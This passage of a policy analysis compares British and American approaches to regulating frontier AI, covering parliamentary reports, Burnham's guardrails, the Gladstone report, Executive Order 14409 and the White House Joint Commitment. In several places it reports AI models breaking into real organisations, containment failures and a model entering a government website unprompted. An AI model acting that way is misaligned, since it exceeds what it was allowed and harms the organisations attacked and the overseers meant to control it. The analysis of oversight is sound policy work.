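### The human rights committee's separate case

The Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in September without relying on forecasts of AI progress. It held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions, mostly about harms from systems already in use. It found that many regulators deal with parts of the problem but none coordinates them, so someone treated unfairly by an AI system may not know where to complain.

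The Joint Committee on Human Rights also objected that powerful developers can pass liability to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems. For example, if an employer buys software that wrongly marks workers for discipline, the employer may be liable even though it can't see how the developer built the model. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

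The Joint Committee on Human Rights has proposed an AI bill that would ban the most dangerous uses, require advance approval for some high-risk ones and create a single regulator. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said the regulator should have "the teeth to ensure enforcement". Sobel also said that no country yet had an approach to AI that was fit for purpose, so the committee isn't simply asking Britain to copy the EU.

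This bill would be much wider than a frontier AI law. It would cover facial recognition systems far from the frontier, but might not give anyone the power to inspect an unreleased model. The two committees' proposals could form one bill, but a wide bill affects more industries and usually takes longer to pass. Ministers could act sooner on a narrow law about access and incident reports, and deal with discrimination, privacy and redress separately.

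Earlier parliamentary advice partly conflicted with this. According to a summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, a House of Lords committee found that the government had focused too much on a narrow view of AI safety. The committee wanted more attention to AI's opportunities and near-term risks, and warned that large firms might capture the regulators. Its call for attention to near-term risks fits the human rights report well, but a government that wanted to delay a frontier law could also cite it.

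### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham answered questions from senior MPs on 30 November, the day after AISI's directors wrote to him. His statement was not a formal reply to either report, but it is the clearest account of the government's position. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails on which Burnham wants countries to agree:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
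- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, and AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

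The four guardrails partly overlap with *Guardrails for growth*, and Burnham suggested to MPs that independent experts might work inside AI companies. But the list includes no protection for whistleblowers, no right to compensation and no definition of unacceptable harm. The first guardrail mentions stepping in but doesn't specify whether the state could overrule a developer. A company could endorse all four and still oppose giving a regulator the power to stop its models.

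Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, asked Burnham whether AI companies would accept the principles, given that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed, which is encouraging but doesn't show that companies would disclose such evidence.

The only bill in the announcement, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would toughen the rules for essential services such as hospitals and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. All of these organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital would therefore have to report a serious attack by an AI agent, but the agent's developer would not have to do so merely because it built the agent. MPs on the business committee had said in October that they would compare the bill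 with their evidence on safety testing and incident reporting, so they may try to close this gap.

Burnham had good reason to put cyber defence first. A cyberattack had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had helped the attackers, although the investigation was not finished. Burnham also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Organisations getting better at recognising such attacks may explain some of the rise, but probably not all of it.

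### Should Britain wait for an international agreement?

Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The main argument for this order is Britain's limited reach. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, and a developer that disliked a British law could delay launching its products in Britain or stop sharing models with AISI. Chinese open-weight models would reach British users whatever Parliament decided.

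An early British law might also clash with the standards that other countries later adopt. If Britain demanded one set of tests and the G20 agreed on another, companies would have to run both, or Parliament would have to amend its law. And Britain might find it easier to bring the United States and China together if it hadn't already committed to a detailed system of its own.

One reason not to wait for the G20 is that it can't pass laws, and any compact would need the support of governments with very different views. The US government opposes a statute at home, voted against the UN's scientific panel and declined to sign the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. The US might accept a compact that imposes no duties, but that wouldn't close Britain's ten gaps.

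Waiting also has a drawback. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold during the year of Britain's presidency. Parliament would then need more time to pass a bill, and a regulator would need time to hire staff.

Britain's limited reach is also a stronger objection to some duties than to others. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and other leading developers have staff and customers in Britain. Parliament could protect those staff when they report dangers and require companies that sell in Britain to report incidents there. California did both without waiting for an international agreement. But a British power to stop training in the United States would be almost impossible to use.

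The government could therefore wait for the G20 to agree on common test standards and risk thresholds, where differences between countries would cause problems, but legislate now on incident reports, whistleblowers and access to models sold in Britain. That would also help Burnham in the negotiations, because Britain is currently asking other countries to ensure independent checks on developers that its own law doesn't require. The best reason to delay an access law is that AISI might lose cooperation in the short term, but Anthropic's reported refusal suggests that access based on goodwill is already uncertain.

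### The Gladstone report

The US government commissioned a much more radical report before any of these British ones. In November 2022 the State Department's nonproliferation bureau, which deals with threats such as nuclear and biological weapons, gave Gladstone AI a $250,000 contract. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* describes Gladstone as a four-person company that briefed officials on AI. The bureau wanted the report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors.

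Gladstone's three writers spoke with more than 200 people, including officials, outside experts and staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They delivered the 247-page report on 26 February 2024, and it became public on 11 March. Its best-known warning is that advanced AI could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species". The two main dangers it identified were that people might use AI in catastrophic attacks, including biological ones, and that developers might lose control of their own systems. Gladstone thought competition made both dangers worse, because companies expected whichever of them built human-level AI first to take most of the profits.

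The interviews gave officials an inside view of the companies, where many safety staff reportedly worried about the incentives behind their executives' decisions. But interviews can't establish how likely the feared outcomes are, and people with serious concerns may have been more willing to talk. Gladstone also wasn't a neutral choice. Its founders had been briefing officials on AI risks since 2021, and the bureau invited bids for the report after some of those briefings. One of the three writers, Mark Beall, left the company and launched a political fundraising group for AI safety laws on the day the report came out.

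Gladstone wanted Congress to make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. A new agency would choose the limit, perhaps just above what developers had used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Companies would need the agency's permission to train and deploy models above a second, lower limit. Gladstone also wanted the government to urgently consider outlawing publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for offenders.

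According to Claims Journal, Gladstone wanted the government to begin with interim safeguards, including export controls, and use the time gained to build up its regulatory capacity. After that, the government would create the new agency and extend the system to other countries. The plan relied on overlapping controls so that the public would still be protected if one failed.

The proposed computing limit would have slowed progress considerably without stopping it. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, by December 2026 they would use about 45 times as much computing power as in March 2024, and a limit fixed at the 2024 level would have banned them. But if better algorithms kept halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, a developer that stayed at the limit could still have made gains equivalent to a 17-fold increase in computing power. Without a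 limit, the equivalent increase would have been about 765-fold (45 × 17).

Gladstone recognised the problem and suggested that the agency consider blocking publication of research on more efficient algorithms. It conceded that this might harm American companies and prove unworkable. The proposal would have turned a rule about a few large data centres into a restriction on what thousands of researchers could publish.

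Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the US government was extremely unlikely to adopt the computing limit without an outside shock. Allen partly sympathized with the concern about open-weight models, but asked whether their developers would move to Europe. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who ran Gladstone, accepted that many people in the industry would find their proposals excessive. They kept the restriction on open weights because users could cheaply remove a published model's safeguards and nobody could undo the release.

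### What became of Gladstone's proposals

According to the report's first page, its recommendations did not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government. The department didn't answer TIME's questions about the report or about whether the bureau had added AI to its list. A nonproliferation bureau can't license American companies, so the main proposals needed an act of Congress, and Congress has not passed one.

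By December 2026 the United States had no federal limit on training, no licensing agency and no ban on publishing weights. It did control exports of advanced chips, as Gladstone recommended. But those controls began in October 2022, a month before the State Department awarded the contract, so the report can't have caused them.

Federal policy then moved further from Gladstone's plan, which called for a licensing system. When the report came out, President Biden's executive order on AI had a lighter system in place, which used computing thresholds to decide which developers had to give the government information. Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, within a year of the report.

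The outside shock Allen mentioned arguably came in the summer of 2026, when several companies' models broke into real organisations. Some members of Congress responded with bills that resemble parts of Gladstone's plan. The SAFE AI Act, for instance, would let the commerce secretary block a dangerous model. But the recent incidents are at least as good an explanation for these bills as the 2024 report.

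### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, before the containment failures became public. Its main request to developers is that they give the government up to 30 days' access to their best hacking models before sharing them with trusted partners such as infrastructure companies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, makes this access voluntary and states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or advance approval. Congress could still create such a system.

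The order's firm instructions apply to the government. Agencies had 30 days to strengthen their cyber defences and set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. They had 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a framework for voluntary access. The attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) argues that the order will protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. A voluntary system has advantages. It started much sooner than a statute could have, and companies may speak more openly to officials who can't punish them. Giving defenders early access to a powerful model also lets them find and fix flaws before criminals have the same tool.

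The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, is more cautious in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It warns that the framework could miss important models if major developers decline to take part, officials define the covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. Companies that take part may face probing questions about their training data and methods. Collecting those secrets in federal systems would also create an attractive target for hackers.

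The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that helped novices make a biological weapon would fall outside it unless the model was also good at hacking. The government also has competing interests. Three days after signing the order, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, so the National Security Agency is helping to judge products that it and its partners want to use.

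The Federation of American Scientists points out that the order gives no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. A bank that got a model a month before its rivals could repair its systems first, so being chosen has commercial value. The Federation wants the government's standards institute to publish criteria based on what each organisation does.

Besides seeking voluntary cooperation, the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. The government can therefore sometimes stop a model without a frontier AI law. But other developers can't tell from one order what would lead to the next, and the public can't be sure that officials would treat another company the same way. A statute could set the grounds for an order and a route of appeal.

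### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies' main promises include monitoring their models' capabilities and alignment, meaning how well the models follow human intentions. They also promised to give oversight staff enough authority to prevent unauthorised hacking, bring in outside evaluators and have an independent board committee review reports on each company's controls.

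The board committee could correct a weakness. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff warnings about its models' cyber security months before the Hugging Face attack, and that executives pressed for faster testing. Directors who received regular reports might have learned of such warnings. But they would still owe their duties to the company, so they might accept a risk that falls mostly on outsiders.

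The White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with people who misuse AI, but that would not help if a company skipped an audit. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to act if a company misled customers about whether it was keeping these promises.

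Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start and said it would not be the only step the companies took. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers can reduce the risks. Pascal says the American people now bear the consequences of the companies' decisions.

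The accord resembles the voluntary commitments that seven companies gave the Biden White House in July 2023, which were meant to ensure that their products were safe before release (Federal Times, *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards*, 2023). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both, and models from all four broke into real systems in 2026. The new accord is better because it asks for outside evaluation and board oversight, but the signatories' record since 2023 is a good reason to doubt that promises alone will be enough.

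The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the accord leaves room for federal legislation. Until then, courts may do some of the regulating. A class action in California accuses OpenAI of breaking a state computer crime law in the Hugging Face attack. According to Duball, the claimants also cite California's frontier AI law to argue that the agents' autonomy doesn't excuse the company. If they win, developers across the country will have a stronger reason to contain their models, but a judgment may take years.

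### Why so much assessment has produced no statute

None of the British and American schemes in the table gives a regulator the power to stop a frontier model.

| Measure | What it asks for | What happens if a company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's testing | Access to models before release | AISI tests the model after release, if at all |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days' access to covered models | The order sets no penalty |
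| Joint Commitment | Monitoring, outside evaluation and board oversight | Possible bad publicity, or an FTC case if the company deceives customers |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Reports of serious attacks on essential services, data centres and IT providers | Fines, once Parliament passes the bill |

The political obstacles differ between the two countries. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the bills it wants, so the long delay since 2024 is mostly ministers' own choice. In the United States, both houses of Congress have to agree on a bill, and Trump could veto it. Better evidence might persuade British ministers to act sooner, but in Washington it would have to persuade many more people, including a president who has already rejected the idea.

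Each government can also find a reason to wait for the other. Britain hosts few of the leading developers and fears losing access to their models, so its ministers can argue that a national law would achieve little without American support. The United States hosts most of the developers and fears losing its lead over China, so its officials can argue that binding rules would help competitors abroad.

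Governments can also commission a report instead of making a decision. In 2024 the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* supported at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation. It also asked the executive branch to share the results of its AI studies to inform legislation. More study was reasonable at the time, but the senators could agree on it without deciding which duties companies should have.

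Some reports go out of date before legislators use them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative proposals of an earlier House task force. He also said consensus was "elusive". Rapid progress is a good reason to keep test scores out of a statute, but a weaker reason to have no statute. A law that lets a regulator access models and update the tests would become obsolete more slowly.

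Both governments have found it easier to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks than to impose binding rules on the companies that build AI. Cyber defence has few opponents, and it protects against attacks that use any developer's model, including foreign and open-weight ones, but it doesn't give anyone the right to inspect those models. The Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift in American policy from making AI behave safely to protecting AI and critical systems from attack.

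The kind of incident may matter too. Australia promised duties for developers after a named company's model entered a government website without being told to. In Britain, the attackers who targeted the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have used AI tools. Burnham had no obvious developer to hold responsible, so he ordered reviews of the incident and of government cyber defences.
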